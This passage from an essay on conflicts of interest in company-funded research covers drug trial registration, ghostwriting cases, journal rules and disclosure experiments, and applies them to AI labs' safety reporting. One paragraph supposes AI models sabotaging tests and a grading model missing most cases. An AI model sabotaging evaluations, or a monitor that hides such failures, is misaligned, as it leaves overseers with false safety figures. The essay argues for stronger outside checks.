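This is weaker evidence against registration than it appears. Rasmussen and colleagues could study only published trials of drugs that had won approval, so they could not tell whether registration had made failed trials public. They counted a trial as registered if it was entered in a register in any year before its first publication, even if that was long after the trial began. Companies may also have been quicker to register the trials they expected to go well. Even after adjustment for the trials' size and design, the result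 was compatible with registration either halving or tripling the odds of a favourable report. Their conclusion that registration does little unless companies must also report the results seems reasonable. The 2007 law had just added that requirement.

Antidepressants allow a fairer comparison, because the FDA's files show which trials are missing. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, 7 (47%) appeared with the FDA's conclusion, compared with about 10% for the older drugs. Six were not published. The last two appeared in one paper, with a different method of handling patients who dropped out. This turned two failed trials into a joint success, and the paper did not give their separate results until the fifth page of its results section.

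Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of the six missing trials. Journals faithfully reported six of the eight unfavourable trials that had a number, but only one of the seven that didn't. This difference may overstate the effect of registration, because five of those seven were trials of one drug, vilazodone. A doctor searching the journals would have found two positive trials of vilazodone and none of the five that failed. Companies may also have registered trials because they already meant to publish them, since publication required registration.

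The improvement may have had other causes too. By the time these drugs reached the market, companies had been sued over hidden antidepressant trials, and the 2008 study had shown that outsiders could catch them. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part, but accept that companies might have improved a good deal without them.

### Missing results and unused fines

Many researchers don't follow the rules on registering trials. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) combined 40 earlier studies and estimated that 53% of published trials were on a register. Only 20% had been registered in advance, according to the 24 studies that checked. Company-funded trials were more likely than others to be on a register.

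Even a registered trial may never report its results. Huser and Cimino (2013), in *Linking ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed to Track Results of Interventional Human Clinical Trials*, followed 8,907 trials that finished between 2006 and 2009. At least three years later, 54.8% had neither posted results nor produced an article formally linked to the register. The true share of missing results must be somewhat lower, because some authors publish without giving the trial's number.

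The FDA's own figure is more recent and covers only trials that very probably fall under the law. FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of these trials had no results on the register. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Nobody could have calculated that percentage before trials were registered, because there was no list of them.

The FDA has hardly used its power to fine. By late 2021, according to Turner and colleagues, it could have collected more than $5 billion. In 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings sent since 2013 and eight formal notices sent since 2021. The column for fines on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices is empty. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, when a campaign group asked the agency to start fining offenders, the agency agreed to publish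 its preliminary warnings but refused to promise fines.

In its defence, the FDA says that warnings usually work. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) call them very effective for the trials that receive them (*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). They add that fewer than 15% of the studies registered in recent years appear to fall under the law, and that universities are slower to report than companies.

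Universities' slowness suggests that many results are missing through neglect, not concealment, which makes a missing result harder to interpret. In the example of the 1,000 products, suppose companies also forget to post 30% of their clean results. The chance that a missing result means a hazard then falls from 77% to 50%, because dishonest companies can pass off concealment as carelessness. A deadline that everyone meets is therefore useful even if most of the late results would have been unremarkable.

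### OpenAI's economists

AI companies study how their products affect jobs as well as safety, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge claims of selective reporting without a register. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a report by *WIRED*, says he told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. *WIRED*'s anonymous sources said the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses and preferred good news, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

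OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it also had to take responsibility for outcomes. Futurism's *Closed Book* summarises his message as saying that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research.

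Neither reply settles the matter. A research team can grow and still publish mostly good news. Staff could take Kwon's message as a reason to add remedies to an unfavourable paper, or to hold it back until they have some. Chatterji also reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and an expert in damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. That reporting line is a conflict of interest even if Lehane has never intervened in a paper.

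Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, had complained earlier. He left in October 2024 and wrote that the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had once berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

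But OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report on how AI may change employment. The company's economists have also estimated that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. This is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't block all bad news, though it may have become more open because of the criticism. We still can't tell whether other unfavourable studies exist. Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a full list, but nobody outside OpenAI has a list of the studies its economists began.

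OpenAI could answer such accusations by announcing each study when it starts. It could go further by using registered reports, which more than 300 journals offer. Editors then decide whether to accept a paper before there are any results. OpenAI would have to approve publication without knowing whether the findings would be favourable, and the journal, at least, would know if the company later withdrew the paper.

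Other technology companies besides OpenAI control what researchers may publish, but which results a company would prefer to withhold depends on what it has been telling the public. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has often warned that AI could automate much office work, so a study that found few job losses might be awkward for Anthropic. In the example of the 1,000 products, a company that wanted to raise the alarm could run three tests and publish only those that indicated a hazard. The chance of a hazard after a published alarm would then be 61% instead of 77%.

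### Listing AI safety tests in advance

The medical rules do not cover safety tests of AI models, and it is unclear whether any lab publishes a list of its planned tests voluntarily. A system card is no substitute, because the lab releases it with the model, when the tests are over. Anyone who wants to know whether a lab registers its tests should ask for an entry that it published before the test began. A useful entry would give:

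- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards are switched on
- the behaviour that the test looks for
- how many times the lab will run the test, and how it will score the answers
- the score that would count as a warning sign
- the date by which the lab will publish the result

AI labs need such a list more than drug companies do, because they can repeat tests much faster. A drug trial can take years, but a lab may be able to rerun a test the same afternoon with slightly different instructions to the model. If a lab makes ten independent tries, with the same error rates as before, and reports only a clean result, that result barely lowers the estimated chance of a hazard, from 30% to 28%.

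Labs could reasonably object that they run too many small tests to list. The journal editors faced a similar objection in 2005 and exempted the earliest trials, which mainly test for major side effects or study how the body handles a drug. A lab could likewise leave out exploratory tests, as long as it never publicly cites them as evidence that a model is safe.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because competitors might learn about an unreleased model from a registry entry, and criminals might learn which dangerous abilities the lab expects to find. But a vague entry may be as useless as a drug trial entry that names only an "investigational drug". US law offers one compromise for medical devices. The maker registers the trial on time, but the entry usually stays hidden until the FDA has cleared the device. The journal editors reject such entries unless the maker agrees to make them public. The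 arrangement would have a further weakness for AI. If entries became public only when the lab released the model, tests of models that the lab used internally and never released would never become public. Opening every entry on a fixed date would avoid this.

Someone would also have to hold the list and check it, perhaps the same body that carries out an outside audit. Medical editors could insist on registration because companies wanted to publish in their journals, but an AI lab publishes its system cards on its own website and needs no editor's approval. Governments and large customers would have to apply the pressure instead, and they could do so by refusing to rely on any safety test that the lab had not listed before running it.

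## Checking who wrote and who analysed the company's study

A company can register a study, publish the result on time and still mislead people, because it often chooses the question, analyses the data and writes the paper itself. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* gives the differences as risk ratios, where 1.27 means that something happened 1.27 times as often in the company-funded studies.

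| | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 company-funded studies would find the same. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

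The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Company-funded studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random or at keeping track of them, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo argues that other funders have no reason to push results in any one direction, so the companies' money must be biasing the results (Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*). That goes a little too far, because a company may pay for a large trial only when it has good reason to expect success, while a public funder may take on more doubtful treatments. But this difference in which treatments are tested can't explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often.

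Companies are also heavily involved in the trials that doctors are most likely to hear about. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of them. Companies helped fund 409 (68%), and 364 of those (89%) favoured the sponsor's product. Company analysts worked on 280 of the 600 trials and were the only analysts on 125. Company employees were listed as authors on 354 trials but as first author on only 27, so most readers would have seen an academic's name first.

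The 89% probably overstates how often company trials succeed, since doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works. Outsiders could seldom check the analysis, which is more worrying. The data were already available for 16 of the 600 trials, and for only one of the 303 that companies fully funded.

### How accurate data can favour the sponsor

Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against half the usual dose of a rival's, and the new drug performs better. Every number in the paper is correct, and an independent statistician who repeats the analysis will get the same answer, but a doctor can learn almost nothing from the trial about which drug to prescribe.

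Companies can make similar choices about which patients to enrol, how long to follow them and what to measure. Sismondo says Merck used most of these techniques in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials have legitimate uses, but they cannot show that a competitor's drug is better.

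A sponsor can also choose a question that draws attention away from its product, even if the study itself is sound. Among research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% looked at highly processed food.

Sometimes it is hard to tell whether the question, the method or the interpretation made the difference. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes laboratory research on whether a type of anaemia drug could help tumours grow. Of 34 studies by researchers without company funding, 32 found that the drug set off cell signals that might do so. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported such signals. This can happen without anyone faking results, but a reader who saw only the company-funded work would not have known there was a problem.

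### How a company ghostwrites a paper

In ghostwriting, company staff or contractors write a paper that does not name them as authors. It usually goes with guest authorship, in which the named authors did little of the work. Sismondo (2007), in *Ghost Management*, describes how a company can control a paper from start to finish:

1. The company pays a contract research firm to run the trial.
2. Its own statisticians analyse the data.
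3. A professional writer drafts the paper, often from an outline by specialists who plan the company's publications.
4. The company asks academics to be the authors, and they may suggest changes.
5. A communications firm steers the paper into a good journal.

In 2007 Sismondo called it an extreme case when a company and its contractors designed, analysed and wrote up a trial. By 2021 he thought most company-sponsored trials were done this way. He notes that 70–75% of drug companies' trial spending goes to contract research firms rather than independent researchers.

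The best-known example is rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx until 2004, when it withdrew the drug for raising the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Lawsuits then made the company's files public. In 2008 Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues reported that Merck employees and hired writers had prepared papers and then recruited academics as authors. Jeffrey Lisse was the first author of a paper that left out some of the deaths in one rofecoxib trial. He later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, then written the first draft of the paper and sent it to him to edit.

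The analysis mattered more than the writing. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used the same files to trace how Merck had reported deaths in trials on patients with Alzheimer's disease or failing memory. In April 2001 the company's internal analysis counted all the deaths and found that the risk was about three times as high with rofecoxib as with placebo. That July Merck sent the FDA an analysis that counted only deaths during or shortly after treatment, which made the danger look much smaller. An academic who received only the second analysis could have written the whole paper and still misled its readers.

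Merck and some of the academics disputed Ross's findings. One named author, a Dr Ferris, said he had played a substantial part in preparing his paper, and that Ross's team had a valid point but had "picked the wrong example", according to American Medical News (2008). Merck pointed out that several of its critics had disclosed being paid consultants to people suing the company. A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same files and confirmed some cases of ghostwriting, but found one of the implicated authors mentioned only in a stranger's grant request to a different company. Ross's team may therefore have counted some people who did nothing wrong.

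A ghostwritten paper can also be plainly false. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle several US government allegations about its drugs. Its plea agreement describes how contractors wrote articles claiming that the antidepressant Paxil was safe and effective for adolescents, although the trial had failed on both its main and secondary measures. As of 2013, Fugh-Berman knew of no researcher in the United States who had been punished for ghostwriting.

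Many papers now name a professional writer in their acknowledgements, along with the company that paid. *How big is the medical writing industry* argues that this reveals little, because "medical writing support" can mean anything from correcting the grammar to planning the argument.

### The glyphosate review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the safety of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its authors, Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, ranking in the top 0.1%.

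Monsanto's internal emails became public in 2017 through a lawsuit over whether glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, so that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. In other emails, according to Undark (2025), staff praised one another for their work on the review, including "writing" it. The published review thanked them only for scientific support. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says this acknowledgement was appropriate. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams broke its rule against ghostwriting.

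The journal did nothing for eight years. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had complained to him until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who also worked on the Exxon studies, asked him to retract the review (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). Meanwhile, scientists and officials kept citing it. Kaurov told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand's health service used it in a 2024 guideline for public health officers (*Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*).

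Van den Berg retracted the review in late 2025. His main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being named as authors. He also wrote that its conclusions about cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although others existed, and that Monsanto might have paid some of the authors without their saying so. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes these passages. (U.S. Right to Know campaigns against the pesticide industry.)

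Sixty-six scientists have called on the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, object that the notice identifies no scientific error. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not share them, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro had explained this. This answers the complaint about missing studies well, but it has no bearing on who wrote the 2000 review.

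Borgert and colleagues also argue that later reviews included the missing studies and reached the same conclusion. Two of the reviews they cite are weak support. Williams led one, published in 2016, and its authors had to correct it in 2018 because they had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto. Helmut Greim, one of the 66 scientists, led the other, published in 2015. The publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 paper over claims of ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The 2015 review did name a Monsanto employee as a co-author, and authors from both papers stand by their work.

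Both sides have conflicts of interest. Ten of the 66 scientists declared work connected with glyphosate or with parties that might have an interest in it. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Jason MacLean, who joined them in seeking the further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

### What the retraction says about glyphosate

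The retraction is evidence about Monsanto's conduct but very weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and Van den Berg took no position on that question. The stronger evidence for glyphosate's safety comes from regulators who assessed the underlying studies themselves. For example, DTN's *Glyphosate Once Again in Science Debate* (2025) reports that Health Canada said the retraction did not affect its conclusions because it had independently evaluated the review's primary sources. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its assessment.

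But such papers can still influence regulators. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, points out that a 2016 assessment for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the 2000 review, and that both considered DNA damage but overlooked other ways a chemical can cause cancer. Much of the data that regulators analyse also comes from studies that manufacturers submitted, so regulators are independent mainly in how they analyse it.

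The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. They disagree partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it will at the doses people encounter. Shaw thinks that glyphosate probably can cause cancer, but that the amount in food is negligible and farm workers face a significantly greater risk.

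The EPA expects to finish an updated assessment early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused Roundup's maker of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). The court was deciding whether states could hold companies liable for leaving out such warnings, not whether the warnings would be true. With fewer lawsuits, the public will probably see fewer emails like the ones that exposed the 2000 review.

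### JAMA's rule

In July 2005 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began to require an academic statistician to analyse the raw data from company-sponsored trials before it would publish the results. Several prominent trials had recently turned out to have unreliable data, improper statistics or missing results. Catherine DeAngelis, the editor, argued that if anyone doubted an analysis, she could call the dean of the statistician's university (American Medical News, 2010). A company statistician reports instead to a manager who may want the drug to succeed.

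Rothman and Evans, in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, objected that companies would simply have to buy an academic analysis. They had a point, since a statistician who depends on such fees also has a conflict of interest. (Rothman worked for a research contractor, so he had a stake in the rule too.)

Some people expected drug companies to boycott the journal. Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* and two competing journals for three years before and three years after the rule began (*JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, 2010). The table shows how many had any company funding or support.

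| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

Wager and colleagues could count only published trials, and *JAMA* had no figures on how many company trials it received or rejected, so the drop may not mean that companies took their trials elsewhere. The details also fit a boycott poorly. Trials that companies funded alone fell by only a fifth, from 49 to 39, while those they funded jointly with others fell from 23 to 5. Academics generally analysed the jointly funded trials already, so the rule should hardly have affected them.

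That study did not measure whether the trials *JAMA* published had become more reliable. If the weaker trials just moved to other journals, doctors as a whole were no better protected from them.

Howard Bauchner, who succeeded DeAngelis, dropped the rule in June 2013. He cited better standards for reporting trials, a better understanding of what makes trials go wrong, more open data and the journal's own experience (Gever, *JAMA Eases Stance on Trials from Industry*, 2013). No other major medical journal had adopted the rule (American Medical News, *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis*, 2013). *JAMA* kept the right to ask for a trial's full data and analyse them itself if its editors had concerns.

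Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) was wrong to take the decision as proof that company research was of very high quality. Bauchner himself still preferred academics to do the analysis. Open data would be a good substitute if companies provided them, but the survey of the 600 most cited trials suggests that they rarely do. An editor who asks for data only when something looks wrong will also miss problems in a paper that looks fine, such as the one Merck could have based on its second count of deaths.

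The case for bringing back the rule is therefore fairly strong, provided that the leading journals adopt it together. Eleven journals announced the registration rule at the same time, which left companies with few good places to publish an unregistered trial. *JAMA* acted alone, so a company that disliked its rule could send the paper to *The Lancet*. Even a universal rule would catch only bad analysis, not flawed trial design, as when the painkiller was tested against half a dose of its rival.

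### Who stands behind a system card

A frontier AI lab usually designs, runs and grades its own safety tests, then writes the system card. It has much the same choices as a drug company. It can compare a new model only with its own previous one, as drug companies compare a drug with their own products. It can give the model two attempts at a dangerous task when a determined criminal would make two hundred. It can also measure something easy, such as how well the model answers a biology quiz, instead of whether the model could help someone grow a virus.

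Strict ghostwriting is less of a problem with a system card, because it appears under the company's name and nobody mistakes it for independent work. The danger is greater when a lab quotes outside experts. If the lab drafted their assessment or could cut sentences from it, their names would mislead readers much as the names of Williams, Kroes and Munro did. When a card names only the company, readers also can't tell whether the people who ran the tests agree with the summary.

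Who graded the results deserves as much attention as who wrote the study, because labs often use an AI model to read transcripts when there are too many for people to read. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests for sabotage. Its grading model flags 12 transcripts, staff read those 12 and decide that 4 show real sabotage, and the lab publishes a rate of 0.4%. An outside analyst then reads 200 of the 988 transcripts that the model did not flag and finds sabotage in 3 of them. That implies about 15 missed cases, for a total of 19 and a rate of 1.9%, nearly five times the published figure. The estimate is rough because it rests on three cases, but without the outside analyst the grader's misses would have gone unnoticed.

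For each important safety claim, a system card should state:

- who chose the test and the score that would count as dangerous, and whether they also helped to build the model
- who ran the test, and how hard they tried to make the model fail
- who or what graded the answers, and how many of the grades people checked, including the passes
- who analysed the results, and whether anyone outside the company repeated the analysis from the raw transcripts
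- who wrote the text, including any AI model that drafted it, and whether legal or publicity staff changed the findings
- who approved the final version, by name or job title, and whether the people who ran the tests signed it
- what outside experts saw, who paid them, and whether the company could edit or block what they wrote

Asking people to declare their use of AI is reasonable. Borgert and colleagues say in their editorial that they used it to turn their summaries of the issues into a rough draft. A lab has more reason to declare it, because the model that drafts the model card or grades the tests may be closely related to the one being tested.

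If a study is vague about who did the analysis, readers should treat it as the company's own, however distinguished the experts it mentions. "External experts reviewed our evaluations" could mean that three specialists spent a month with the transcripts, or that one specialist read a draft over a weekend. "We found no evidence of sabotage" doesn't identify who looked for it.

Naming individuals may expose junior staff to harassment or make them afraid to write bluntly. A lab could instead publish job titles and give the names to a regulator or an auditor. But at least one senior person should sign publicly for the safety conclusions. Otherwise, if the conclusions turn out to be wrong, the company could say that somebody else wrote them, as Lisse said of his rofecoxib paper.

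## Declaring financial interests and what readers do with the declaration

A declaration of interests is a public statement of who pays a speaker and what the speaker owns. Declaring interests is easy for a company, since nobody has to give up money or hand over data. That may be why almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes a declaration and many require nothing else, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011). But a declaration helps readers only if it is complete and they draw the right conclusion from it, and neither is certain.

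### What people have to declare

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what counts as an interest, who must declare it, how far back they must look and who checks. Most leading medical journals use a form from the journal editors' committee that also made companies register trials. On it, authors declare all support for the work itself, however old, and other ties from the past 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, travel, patents, shares and share options. For AI, the list should also include free computing time and access to a company's data or unreleased models, because a researcher whose next paper depends on a company's data has good reason not to annoy the company.

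Journals differ in how far back authors must declare financial interests. *Nature* covers the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, so a researcher whose last Google grant ended four and a half years ago would have to declare it only in *Science*.

Authors usually have to declare their interests in their papers, but experts who talk to reporters seldom do. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* (Dunn, Coiera and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of 425 newspaper articles about the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic. Only three of the articles mentioned the competing interests of the researchers they quoted. Academics with such interests were more likely than others to overestimate the risk or promote antiviral drugs, so declarations would have helped readers judge alarming statements as well as reassuring ones.

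Many people also fail to declare their interests. In one set of Danish treatment guidelines, 96% had at least one author with a conflict of interest, but only 2% declared it.

In the United States, readers can check doctors' declarations against reports from the companies that pay them. A 2010 law, the Sunshine Act, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2014 the government has published these reports in a searchable database called Open Payments, which soon covered about 546,000 doctors. The database can include a consulting fee that a doctor forgot to declare, but it misses any payments that companies fail to report and payments to people the law doesn't cover.

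Publishing the payments seems to have had mixed effects. According to research summarised in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, the federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies paid more to fewer doctors. After Massachusetts passed its own disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They also prescribed fewer cheap generic versions, which suggests they became more cautious in general, not just less loyal to the companies that paid them.

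Dunn and colleagues want a worldwide public register of researchers' interests. Companies and universities would enter payments directly, and the register would keep a dated record of every change and generate the declaration for each new paper. They want journals and funders to require an up-to-date entry. A voluntary register for British doctors had attracted just over 250 entries.

### Whether doctors discount company-funded trials

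The best-known experiment on declared funding is *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012). The researchers sent each of 503 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

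The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But naming a drug company as the funder cut the odds of a more favourable answer by about a third compared with not mentioning funding, whether the question was about the trial's rigour, the doctor's confidence in it or willingness to prescribe. The doctors trusted NIH-funded trials most.

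Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors had marked down high-quality and low-quality company-funded trials by similar amounts. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried his team, who thought a trial's rigour should count for more than its funding.

Two European trials found no such effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked Dutch psychiatrists to rate a summary of a trial of "vinquerine", a fictional antipsychotic. Half the summaries stated that a drug company had funded the trial and that its second author was a consultant to the company. The 393 psychiatrists in the analysis gave the version declaring company funding an average of 4.64 out of 10 for credibility and the other version 4.76, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

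The readers were more sceptical of good news, rating the trial 0.81 points less credible when vinquerine beat the standard drug than when it did no better. On average, they gave 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply this to the summary in front of them. Those who had recently met a drug company's sales representative rated the trial 0.63 points more credible, though the visits may not have been the reason.

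Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. The summary either didn't mention money, named the funder, or named the funder and listed the authors' financial ties. Compared with doctors who saw no mention of money, those who saw only the funder's name were 0.2 points more confident on a 10-point scale, and those who also saw the authors' ties were 0.4 points less confident. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

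### Why the trials disagree

These results may conflict less than they seem to, because all three groups of doctors may have discounted company-funded trials slightly. The American result, a one-third cut in the odds, is roughly equivalent to lowering the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The French trial was only large enough to reliably detect an effect of half a standard deviation or more. The Dutch result is consistent with a drop of almost half a point, which would be about as large as the American effect.

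The American doctors also had more reason to think about funding. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), they knew the trials were imaginary and that the researchers wanted to see how funding affected their judgement. The Dutch and French doctors knew only that the research was about how they evaluated studies. Each also read only one summary, so they had no publicly funded trial to compare it with, and some may not have noticed the line about funding at the bottom. Many of those who saw no funder may have assumed a drug company had paid anyway.

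How close the authors are to the company may also matter. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes an older experiment in which readers of the *BMJ* found a paper on shingles less believable when its authors were employees of a drug company. Readers may discount company scientists more than company-funded academics, because a salary is harder to overlook than a grant.

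People who aren't doctors can react strongly to a company's name. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked Americans how fair the research team for a planned food safety study would be. The team was one of the 15 possible combinations of Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning non-profit. Including Kellogg's lowered the average score by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale in an experiment on trans fats with 526 people, and by 0.73 points in one on genetically modified grain with 627.

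Adding respectable partners did little to offset the lower scores of teams that included Kellogg's. The Union of Concerned Scientists raised the score by 0.41 and 0.27 points, and Purdue and the government agencies made no clear difference. In the trans fat experiment, a team of all four partners scored lower than any team without Kellogg's.

Besley and colleagues left out anyone who could not identify the partners afterwards, so everyone they counted had noticed the company. The study that participants were judging had not happened yet, so they had no methods or results to assess. Readers probably rely most on a company's name when they have little else to go on, as is usual when they read about a lab's unreleased model.

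### Advisers who declare and then exaggerate

A declaration can also change what the speaker says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Other students, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

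Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the second incentive. The six jars held $18.16 on average. The table uses the figures in Cain's dissertation, which describes the experiment in full.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undeclared | Adviser paid for high guesses, declared |
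|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by about $2.50. But the advice had gone up by $4, so their guesses were higher and their errors larger than if nobody had told them.

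Students in the experiment tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice sometimes brought the estimators closer to the truth. In the declared group, the average guess was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were so scattered that the group's errors were still the largest. This group also earned less, though the difference was only just too small to rule out chance.

Advisers who declare a conflict of interest may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel that the declaration gives them permission to exaggerate, since the listener has had fair warning. In a later experiment, people thought giving misleading advice was less unethical if the adviser had declared the conflict first.

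Cain and his co-authors repeated the experiment with 261 people and the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which people were better at estimating. The advisers wrote out their declarations by hand, and each stayed with the same estimator for four rounds. The estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. In a more recent repeat of the house-price experiment, advisers again exaggerated more after a declaration, but there was little sign of harm to the estimators until the results of both experiments were combined. Some other experiments have found that declaring a conflict makes advisers less biased, so the effect depends on the setting.

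*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) tested only the listeners, who saw photographs of coin jars online and received the average advice from the original experiment. The listeners' errors, measured against unbiased advisers' estimates of the jars' value, averaged $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with an undeclared conflict and $6.49 with a declared one. This supports the finding that listeners discount advice from conflicted advisers too little. It doesn't retest whether advisers exaggerate, because Robertson gave the declared group the more exaggerated advice.

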